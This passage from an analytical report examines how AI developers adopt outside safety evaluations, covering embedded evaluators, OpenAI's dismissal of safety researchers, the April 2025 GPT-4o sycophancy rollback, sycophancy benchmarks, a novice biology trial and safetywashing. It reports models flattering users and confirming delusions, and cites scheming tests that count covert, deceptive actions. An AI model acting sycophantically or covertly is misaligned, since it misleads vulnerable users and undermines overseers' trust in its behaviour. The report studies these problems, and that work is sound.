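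Accenture does not appear to meet the condition on other business. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic launched a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff, according to eWeek's *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Massive AI Partnership* (2025). Anthropic also said it planned to develop products with Accenture for regulated industries such as finance. A damaging evaluation of Claude could hurt sales that both companies hope to make. This does not show that Accenture would soften a finding, but it gives Accenture the kind of incentive the researchers wanted to rule out.

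David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The letter's conditions concern ownership, business and payment, so an evaluator could meet all of them and still have close personal ties to a company. Goodfire's position is also awkward because, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites, OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

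Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The daily access is similar, but unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, and they negotiate the terms with them. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic had since become more open in its talks.

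### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any of the company's intellectual property.

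OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside group. OpenAI said it remained committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in a letter from the three researchers.

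The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. OpenAI has not specified what the researchers mishandled, and their version depends on what they say managers told them. The case still matters for the transfer of methods, because evaluators and company staff have to talk in detail to learn from each other. The three researchers warned that their dismissals had a chilling effect on former colleagues. If so, employees may now be more cautious even in conversations that OpenAI permits.

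### Does the company keep the method?

A company has adopted an outside evaluator's method when its own staff can run it after the evaluator has left. The best public evidence of this would be the company's own results from the method in a later system card, as with the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models. An evaluator's verdict in a system card is much weaker evidence of adoption, however expert the evaluator is.

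Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI partly meets this standard. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes tests that the two organisations built together to count covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to reason about a set of rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. OpenAI warned that the models might have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

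OpenAI used these tests to find out whether a change in training had worked, not just to receive an outside evaluation. The tests stayed in use after the first experiment, and OpenAI pointed readers to updated results in GPT-5's system card. But Apollo was a partner in the work, so the results do not show that OpenAI could maintain the tests or write new scenarios alone.

Anthropic's public relationship with METR has lasted longer, but it consists mostly of METR's judgments of Anthropic's work. METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic may well have learned to anticipate METR's objections and to test its own arguments more strictly before sending them. It could equally still be relying on METR to find the weak points.

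Methods can also pass from a company to its evaluator. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress relied partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. By this measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had reported 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Since METR used Anthropic's version of the index, it checked the data and the interpretation more than the index itself.

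OpenAI has also shared testing methods with evaluators. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave METR a guide to setting up the Codex harness, the software through which the model uses tools. In guidance for outside evaluators, OpenAI argues that a standard harness suits comparisons between systems but can understate what a model can do. That is a sound reason to use the company's software when measuring capabilities, but a flaw in that software could then affect both the company's test and the outsider's, which weakens the case for treating them as independent.

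Goodfire's work may change OpenAI's daily practice the most, since it is meant for the researchers who train the models. If they keep using Goodfire's platform after the engagement, that would be a form of lasting adoption, although OpenAI would depend on another company's product. Transluce's review could have a lasting effect if OpenAI fills the gaps the review finds. The follow-on assessment planned for 2027 would also include information that outsiders rarely see about how test results inform release decisions.

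Too few reports have been published so far to judge what changes. By 23 November, METR had published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, but its list of publications does not attribute either to the embedded team. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, had also published the results of three weeks of testing at OpenAI, before the November agreements. If the new engagements began when OpenAI signed the agreements, Transluce's six weeks would end in late December and Apollo's four months in mid-March 2027.

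## When have developers known a finding but not run the test?

OpenAI has given an unusually detailed account of how test results led to a release decision. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that flattered users and encouraged some of them in dangerous ideas. Researchers had been measuring such sycophancy since at least 2022, and OpenAI's own rules for its models discouraged it, but its release process didn't include a test for it.

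A similar gap exists in biology, where companies worry that AI could help novices make a virus. The missing test is a randomised trial, which takes months and needs a laboratory.

### What the published sycophancy tests measured

Two studies by Anthropic researchers had supplied a finding and ways to test for it. Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write test questions in bulk. In their sycophancy questions, an imaginary user describes himself and his views, then asks for the model's opinion on a subject such as politics or philosophy. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) still scores opinion questions this way. A model that ignored the user's views would give a conservative and a liberal the same answer, so on two-option questions it would match an evenly divided group of users half the time.

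Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested other kinds of pressure. In one test, the user asks for comments on a text and says that he likes or dislikes it, which should make no difference to the model's assessment. In another, the user questions a correct answer to see whether the model abandons it. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), an audit of a later benchmark, Laban and colleagues challenged ten models on seven tasks with only the question "are you sure?", and the models changed 46% of their answers on average.

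Sharma and colleagues also traced the behaviour to training that rewards agreeable answers over correct ones. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes part of the evidence, which used 266 common misconceptions. Preference models, which predict which answers people will like, often scored a well-written reply that confirmed the misconception higher than a more accurate one.

### The April update

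OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to its 2 May account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

According to user reports collected by Georgetown Law, ChatGPT told one user who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls that it was proud of them. After an hour's conversation, it insisted that another user was a divine messenger. Even a rare failure of this kind could affect many people, because ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem.

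OpenAI suspects a cause much like the one in the 2023 study. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreement. In some cases, it found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations added to the effect, but it had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

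### Which checks could stop the release

OpenAI said that only some of the checks in its review process that spring were blocking evaluations, meaning that their results could stop or delay a release.

| Check | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed sets of prompts | Estimated how useful the model would be |
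| Expert spot checks | Staff talked to the model and judged its behaviour | Gave an opinion, with no fixed pass mark |
| Main safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users | Could block a launch |
| Hallucination and deception tests | False statements and misleading behaviour | Mostly tracked progress |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Showed whether users liked the model |

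OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, and it reserved further tests for models that might pose severe risks.

Neither the blocking nor the tracking group included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI writes that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while" and was researching related problems, such as models that mirror their users, but this research had not become part of the release process. It also had not asked its expert testers to look for sycophancy. On the grades of adoption set out earlier, OpenAI had changed its policy because of the problem but had not used anyone's method to check whether the model complied.

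Some testers nevertheless said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed this against good offline evaluation results and an A/B test in which users seemed to like the model, and decided to launch. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison said OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' concerns.

The A/B test was also a poor way to settle this disagreement. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If training taught the model to win approval by flattery, the test would count that approval as a success. The testers' impressions were vaguer, but they did not depend on whether ordinary users enjoyed the flattery.

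### Would a published test have caught the problem?

OpenAI could have run a published test with little effort. Georgetown Law points to two public sets of sycophancy questions, one of them from Anthropic. A new test needn't take long to build, either. On 30 April, days after the update, Thacker (2025), in *Introducing the Glazing Score*, presented a sycophancy benchmark he had built with one friend. A quick test like this may be crude, but OpenAI could have given the old and new versions of GPT-4o the same questions and looked for a rise in sycophancy.

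It is less certain that the tests would have shown the rise. Models can be sycophantic in several largely unrelated ways. Syco-bench tests separately whether a model takes the user's side in a dispute, mirrors the user's views, judges work differently depending on who wrote it, and accepts delusions. *PARROT* (2025) reports correlations below 0.3 between these tests, so a model's score on one explains less than 9% of the variation in another. A model could avoid mirroring a user's political opinions and still agree that the user is a prophet. Sharma's test of comments on a user's text comes closer to what went wrong in April, but it does not cover delusions that build up over an hour. ELEPHANT, a later benchmark, comes closer still because it tests whether a model excessively protects the user's self-image.

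Some scores are also hard to turn into a rule for releases. SycEval challenges a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful rebuttals. Models gave way in about 58% of cases, but as *PARROT* notes, most of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one. A limit on the total would penalise models for correcting themselves. *FIGS* (2026), which proposes its own test, similarly criticises ELEPHANT because ordinary warmth can count towards sycophancy, which makes a colder model look better. A company would need to decide which changes it objects to before choosing a threshold.

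Tests made after the rollback do not settle the question, because they measured other versions. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025), Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, asked what sycophancy tests would have shown. He concluded that ChatGPT's problems were "far from fixed" and might have been over-corrected (quoted in Tangermann, *What Happens If You Tell ChatGPT You’re Quitting Your Job*). Tangermann's magazine, Futurism, got mixed results from its own trials. ChatGPT was enthusiastic about a business that peels other people's oranges, but wary of one that had people post their spare change to a central office. A handful of prompts can support either impression, so a company needs to run a fixed set of prompts and count the results.

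That summer, as part of the exchange with OpenAI, Anthropic tested versions of GPT-4o available in June. It warned that many of its findings would not carry over to the ChatGPT product. But the exchange found sycophancy that sometimes went as far as confirming delusions, according to Techzine (2025). Tests that simulate longer conversations can evidently elicit the kind of behaviour users reported in April.

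Users noticed the change within days, so a before-and-after comparison on a varied set of tests would probably have given some warning. It is more doubtful that the warning would have stopped the launch. OpenAI already had tests for hallucination and deception, and it used them mostly to track progress. It could have added a sycophancy test, seen a bad score, and still launched because of the A/B results. But OpenAI's decision-makers seem to have trusted numbers more than impressions, so a measured rise in sycophancy might have persuaded them when the testers could not.

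### OpenAI's own tests since then

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to consider blocking a launch over a model's behaviour, including personality and deception, even when A/B test results look good. It planned to let volunteers try some models early.

The first published results came in August, in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI gave its models conversations representative of real ChatGPT use and scored the replies for sycophancy (lower is better).

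| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, sycophancy was also 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures came from random samples of real replies, so the improvement extended beyond prepared conversations.

OpenAI's method is private, and the card doesn't explain what a score of 0.145 means in terms of actual replies. OpenAI had good reason to test realistic conversations, since the April failure occurred in conversations, not multiple-choice answers. But it didn't report results from any published sycophancy test alongside its own.

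OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the graders used in training and in the test missed the same kinds of flattery, GPT-5 could have learned to avoid only the kinds that both detected. Georgetown Law reports experts' warnings that models may develop sycophancy that is harder to detect. A test not used in training would help check for this.

OpenAI could also have checked the new test more directly by running it on the version of GPT-4o it had withdrawn. Instead, it compared GPT-5 with the most recent GPT-4o. If it had published a much worse score for the withdrawn version, readers would know that the test could detect the failure that prompted it.

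In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced new test sets for related risks, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, nor its *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has a section headed sycophancy. OpenAI may still be measuring it, since the July card includes a broader forecast of misaligned behaviour, based on past ChatGPT conversations, which could include sycophancy.

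The August card does contain a small test of the promise about blocking. In simulated conversations with difficult users, GPT-5.6 Sol violated OpenAI's policy on self-harm in 9.9% of its messages, three times the 3.3% rate of the model it replaced. OpenAI acknowledged that the difference was statistically significant, but it had seen no increase in undesirable responses in online experiments, and it released the model with a promise to keep monitoring.

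OpenAI again favoured evidence from real use over an unfavourable test. The decision was easier to defend than the one in April 2025, because this time the online evidence concerned bad responses rather than users' approval, and the test used deliberately hard cases. But serious failures over self-harm may be too rare to appear in a limited experiment. The card gives no score at which the test would have blocked the release.

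### Anthropic's count in real conversations

Anthropic published the early tests and later measured sycophancy in its own product. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), its researchers sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and reduced them to about 639,000 from different users. In about 38,000 of these, the user asked what to do in their own life. A second Claude model then judged whether Claude was willing to push back, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

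Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships. Relationships were a much more common subject than spirituality, at 12% of the conversations, and by these figures accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. In a typical case, Claude agreed that a user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user pushed back and 9% of those in which the user did not. This also supports the older tests' assumption that pressure from the user matters. However, Claude should reconsider when the user supplies a relevant new fact, and an automatic judge may not always distinguish that from sycophancy.

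Anthropic used the results to write artificial relationship conversations for training. It then tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, presenting the earlier replies as the new model's own. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Starting from a bad reply makes the test harder, but choosing conversations in which older models had failed tends to favour a newer model with different weaknesses. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because much else changed between the models.

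Because the conversations are private, the study is better for learning how often sycophancy occurs in Claude than for comparing Claude with ChatGPT.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Question sets such as the Virology Capabilities Test do not measure whether a model helps beginners get further in a laboratory. To find that out, researchers have to give some beginners the model, withhold it from others, and compare their work.

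Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI along with the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through five tasks that together represent the main steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

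Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. So few people succeeded that this result says little. In planning the trial, the team had assumed success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. A common approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

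where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The constants give a 90% chance of detecting a true improvement, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With the planned rates, *n* is about 72, close to the 75 that the team had aimed for. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, each group would need almost 350 people.

The team then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are compatible with no benefit, but probably not with a tripling. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it carries less weight than a planned one. There were other signs of modest help. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate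 steps tracked.

Hong and colleagues had picked the models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test and ProtocolQA, so the small benefit shows that a model can score high on such tests without helping beginners much. The participants may not have known what to ask or how to spot a wrong answer. 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, because newer models and more practised users might do better.

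### Developers' own trials

Developers have published few hands-on laboratory studies. Hong and colleagues describe earlier studies of this type, which include work that Anthropic reported in 2025, as rare and either short, limited to ten or fewer participants, or both. Most other public studies with human participants tested how well people could write plans or find information. One of these, by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), had 100 participants. Such studies are much easier to run, but they don't test the manual skill that makes laboratory work hard.

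Other companies' public evidence relies more on question tests, and some had disclosed no biological tests when Ho and Berg reviewed them in 2025. Developers may have run larger trials privately.

A company can also adopt safeguards without running a trial. OpenAI's threshold for "High" biological risk concerns whether a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, which is close to what a trial measures. When it released GPT-5, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. That was sensible, because waiting for a trial would have meant delaying the model or releasing it with weaker protection. But a company that wanted to claim that a model gives novices little help could not rely on precaution. It would need evidence from trials with people, or poor results from the model even on the question tests.

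### Why the two tests went unused

OpenAI could have run a sycophancy test in the time it took to run its other offline evaluations. It lacked a step for bringing the problem from its research teams into the release process, and a rule that required it to act on a bad result. Doubts about which published test was best were a reason to run several.

The trial is difficult for anyone to run. Participants attended an average of 37 sessions and worked about 22,600 hours in total, and the team needed a secure laboratory and ethical approval. The time a trial takes is just as serious an obstacle. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before May 2025, or one about every ten weeks, and an eight-week trial would take up most of that interval before anyone analysed the data. During the trial, OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and the researchers had to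 add both to the models on offer. The paper came out six months after the last session.

It would therefore be unreasonable to expect each company to repeat this trial for each model. Companies can share the cost, and to some extent they already do, since their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, helped fund this trial. A shared trial every year or so could show how scores on question tests relate to how much models help novices in practice, and companies could use the cheaper question tests in between. For now there is only one large trial to calibrate against, and its models date from mid-2025. A developer that cites it as reassurance about a 2026 model would have to show that the new model's advantage over the older ones doesn't give novices more help in the laboratory.

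## Why do companies adopt some methods and leave others?

Expense is enough to explain why a company wouldn't repeat an eight-week laboratory trial, but not why it would skip a set of questions it could run in an afternoon. People who write and use tests give other reasons: the test doesn't match the product, the result would be awkward to publish, or nobody would act on it. The evidence for these reasons comes mainly from 34 interviews in three studies. None of the studies names the interviewees' employers, so it is unclear how many, if any, worked for the largest developers.

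### What people say

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five benchmark authors, four of whom worked in industry. The interviewees hoped that published benchmarks would help people compare models and hold developers to account, but they seldom learned whether anyone used theirs. Those in industry relied on other methods to test products.

Not hearing about adoption can also discourage authors from updating their tests. One had planned to keep improving his benchmark, but lost the incentive because he couldn't tell whether anyone had adopted it. Only one of the five regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. As tests age, companies have more reason to ignore them, and their authors hear even less about adoption. Five people are too few to show how common this is. They had also worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, so their experience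 may not apply to biological tests like the Virology Capabilities Test.

*More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. Eight worked on products, eight in research and three in policy. The product group included a nurse and a venture capitalist, so the sample is much broader than the safety teams of AI developers. Hardy and colleagues found people through their own contacts, recommendations and social media, and relatively few of them had rejected benchmarks.

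All 19 interviewees used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score was more likely to stop a model than a good score was to clear it. One research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, but a software developer had never seen anyone decide for or against a launch because of a benchmark. In the transcripts, Hardy and colleagues marked 10 passages in which a result determined a decision, 14 in which it influenced one and 2 in which it had no influence. One person could supply several passages, so these counts don't measure how often benchmarks matter, but they suggest that the software developer's experience was not universal.

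Hardy and colleagues compared the answers with a standard theory that people are more likely to take up a new technology if it seems useful and easy to use, if others expect them to use it, and if their organisation can support it. Public benchmarks generally did well on ease, expectations and support, but the people in product and policy doubted that they were useful enough. Making the benchmarks easier to run would therefore have done little to change their minds.

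Business reasons came up more directly in the ten interviews that Reuel and colleagues held in autumn 2025. Five interviewees worked for companies, two for non-profit groups, two at universities and one for a civil society organisation. One company employee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another said that a company runs evaluations because it wants to know its risks and decide which ones to accept.

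The interviewers' questions about these motives may have shaped the answers. In the interview guide, interviewees see charts of developers' reporting before they are asked to explain the trends, and the question about barriers includes time, legal risk, reputational damage and lack of resources as possible answers. The interviews are therefore good evidence that practitioners find these explanations credible, but weak evidence of which matters most. They concerned social effects such as bias and emissions, and a company may treat tests for weapons or hacking differently.

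### Cost and deadlines

The cost of a test depends heavily on how much human judgement it requires. A company can run a multiple-choice test with little more than a script, computing time and someone to check the output. It has to find, train and pay people to grade free conversations or measure a human baseline. Several people interviewed by Hardy and colleagues said that the expense of human annotation put them off extensive manual testing, even though they thought benchmarks could not replace it. A researcher who built a mental health benchmark told Li and colleagues that he had held group training sessions and several rounds of annotation with clinical experts, who were hard to bring together.

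Even with enough money, a company can't immediately hire staff who know how to design such a study. In interviews by Reuel and colleagues, one person at a non-profit cited a lack of research personnel, and one at a company said that designing new evaluation frameworks was extremely time-consuming. A team with these limits might keep the questions from a published study but drop the human comparison, which would save most of the expense but make the score much harder to interpret.

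Deadlines favour short tests even when a company can afford long ones. A research scientist who built safety-related benchmarks told Hardy and colleagues that poor results had led to late nights, as coworkers tried to get a corrected model ready before release. A team can repeat a one-day test on the corrected version, but the company may replace a version before a month-long test of it is complete.

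Long tests may therefore finish too late to affect a model's release. Reuel and colleagues' data contain some evidence of this. Of the 1,493 evaluation results that developers had published about their own models, 191 came after release, and these tended to be more thorough. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, for example, appeared a year and a half after the model. But a company might also delay an unflattering result until it would attract less attention, and the researchers call their observations preliminary because there are so few late results.

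### Reputation and legal risk

A company that fears a bad result can keep the score private or not run the test at all. Keeping the score private is usually enough to avoid embarrassment in front of customers. A company more worried about courts may prefer not to run the test, because a written record could show that it released a model despite a known danger. Reuel and colleagues suggest that policies such as legal safe harbours, which protect people from penalties under set conditions, could reduce developers' fears.

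Legal risk can also encourage testing, because a company that never looked for an obvious danger may seem negligent. One interviewee listed regulatory compliance among the reasons to run evaluations. Whether legal risk leads to more or less testing overall depends on the law and on how likely the company thinks a bad result is. The interviewees' remarks about looking bad are mostly about what companies report, so they are better evidence that companies withhold results than that they avoid running tests.

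Fear of bad publicity can make a company test more for harms that the public readily recognises. A university researcher told Reuel and colleagues that companies focus on toxic language because it fits how they already think about risks to their reputation, while bias and unequal performance are less obvious to them. A company employee added that sensitive content had attracted more work on data and measurement than vaguer subjects. Such work produces better tests, which companies can adopt more easily. This fits the finding that developers reported most consistently on sensitive content.

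Good publicity can have the same effect. A company that reports a popular benchmark invites comparison with its rivals, and one that leaves it out may seem to have something to hide. A doctoral student told Hardy and colleagues that people use certain ability tests because everyone else does. Customers can add pressure too. The researchers marked four passages that described running a benchmark because a customer had asked for it, rather than for the information. If a few large customers insisted on a particular safety test, companies might adopt it.

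Some interviewees were more cynical. One benchmark author told Li and colleagues that companies often develop and publicise safety benchmarks as part of a public relations campaign. The venture capitalist told Hardy and colleagues that public benchmarking had become "like propaganda". Both gave opinions about the industry rather than accounts of how a particular company chose a test.

### Control over the test and the launch

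Companies may also prefer tests they design themselves. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that developers have an incentive to do this work themselves so they can shape the tests. These tests may be better, because staff know technical details that outsiders can't see and can fit a test into the company's routine. But a company could also design a test that looks rigorous but is easy to pass. Outside testers may also be tempted to make tests easy if companies prefer to hire lenient testers, so outside tests aren't necessarily stricter.

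Delaney and colleagues also found 80 papers on making AI systems safe that three leading developers (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) published from January 2022 to July 2024.

| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Using human feedback in training | 31 |
| Understanding models' internal workings | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Seven other subjects combined | 11 |

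Training with human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes chatbots much more helpful. Its first place in the table therefore fits the view that companies favour safety work that improves their products. The ranking doesn't prove this, because the count leaves out unpublished work and puts each paper under only one subject. The count is also now mainly of historical interest, since it ends before MASK and Petri appeared, and it covers research that the companies wrote, not methods they adopted from others.

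A private test also has practical advantages. An AI engineer told Hardy and colleagues that his team kept its datasets private and made sure its model suppliers would not train on them. Staff can also change a private test whenever users' behavior changes, because its scores don't have to stay comparable with other companies' scores.

The value of any of these tests depends partly on who decides when to release a model. If a safety team reports to a manager who alone makes that decision and will keep to a promised date whatever the results, the team has little reason to spend a month on a better test. OpenAI, for example, released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o even though its leaders knew that testers had doubts about it.

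When a test can stop a launch, everyone who wants the launch has a reason to argue for an easy test or a lenient threshold. xAI's lenient MASK limit would have suited them, although no public evidence shows that this is why xAI chose it.

A blocking test also needs a clear decision rule, which the most informative tests may not provide. The research scientist who built safety benchmarks said that his team rarely reported a single number, because one measure often improves while another gets worse. This frustrated developers, who wanted a single score they could work to improve. A set of mixed results describes a model better than one score does, but a manager can overrule it more easily.

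### An invented cost-benefit comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how these incentives can favour a poor test without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a new model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Releasing the model with the flaw would cost the company $40 million in refunds, repairs and lost customers. Fixing the flaw before release would cost $4 million, so finding it in time saves $36 million. The company can choose between a quick test and a thorough one that delays the launch by two weeks. Neither test ever raises a false alarm.

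| | Quick test | Thorough test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and computing | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Sales lost through delay | $0 | $1,500,000 |
| Chance of finding the flaw if it exists | 10% | 80% |
| Expected saving for the company | $180,000 | $1,440,000 |
| Net benefit for the company | $130,000 | −$560,000 |
| Net benefit if the flaw also costs other people $100 million | $630,000 | $3,440,000 |

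The expected saving is the chance of a flaw, times the chance of finding it, times $36 million. For the thorough test, that is 0.05 × 0.8 × $36 million, or $1.44 million, less than the test's $2 million cost. The quick test is still the better choice for the company, even though it misses nine flaws out of ten. In the last row, the thorough test is far better because it prevents harm to people who have no say in the choice.

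The company would choose the thorough test, even if it ignored harm to others, if it thought the probability of a flaw was above about 8%. It would also choose the thorough test if it could start early enough to avoid the delay, because the net benefit would then be $940,000. But if managers were going to launch whatever the result, neither test would save anything, and the quick one would waste less money.

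Real companies can't fill in such a table with much confidence. They would run the test partly to find out how likely a flaw is, and a team that expects a good result will tend to underestimate that chance.

### When a published test doesn't fit the product

A company can also have a good reason not to use a published test, since the test may not measure anything important about its product. A research scientist who built safety benchmarks told Hardy and colleagues that public ones were unsuitable because his company defined safety by its own policy. For example, a homework tutor for children might have to refuse a question about drug doses that a service for drug users should answer. A benchmark that always counts an answer to that question as unsafe would misclassify the service's correct answer.

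The format of a test can cause a similar mismatch. A researcher working on medical AI said that models' results on multiple-choice questions did not reflect their performance in clinical settings. Hardy and colleagues also cite a study of five AI tools in an American hospital. Developers had measured the tools' accuracy against experts' labels, but none met the expectations based on those figures.

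Part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what is safe. The mental health benchmark's author told Li and colleagues that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Some benchmark authors see such disagreement as a flaw to remove, while another argued that it reflects real differences between cultures and that a good test should include them. Authors often require a minimum level of agreement between raters and drop the borderline cases that fall short. This makes the answer key more reliable, but the dropped cases may be the ones where a company most needs help.

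Outsiders also lack the material for a realistic test, which requires knowing what people ask a product and how the conversations develop. Developers have records of those conversations but usually can't publish them without invading users' privacy. The tests that fit a product best are therefore likely to be private, and even a conscientious company might report results from few published tests.

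This explanation fits some subjects better than others. A model's ability to solve problems in a virology laboratory depends very little on the company's customers or policies, so a company can't easily dismiss a virology test as irrelevant to its product. The same is true of many attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

Poor fit also doesn't stop companies from publishing scores. One software developer told Hardy and colleagues that many of the questions in MMLU, the general knowledge test, were irrelevant or wrong, yet MMLU became a standard part of companies' reports. Companies may publish such a score for comparison and rely on other tests when they make decisions. If so, poor fit would explain well which tests they use in private, but not why they publish so many more ability scores than safety scores.

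### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) offers a more suspicious explanation. Its title refers to presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. A company can do this if a safety benchmark mainly measures how capable a model is, because a larger model will then score better without any work on safety. The paper argues that companies often do this to look responsible, especially under pressure from the public or regulators.

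To find out which benchmarks allow this, they collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A standard technique, principal component analysis, then gave them the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most. If *B* is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model, and *w* is the list of weights, the models' capability scores are

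*c* = *Bw*

These scores captured about 71% of the variation in the original table. Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, from safest to least safe. The correlation between the two rankings is 100% if they are identical, −100% if one is the reverse of the other, and near zero if they are unrelated.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
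|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Finding an answer that the text supports | 76.8% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31.4% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
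| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

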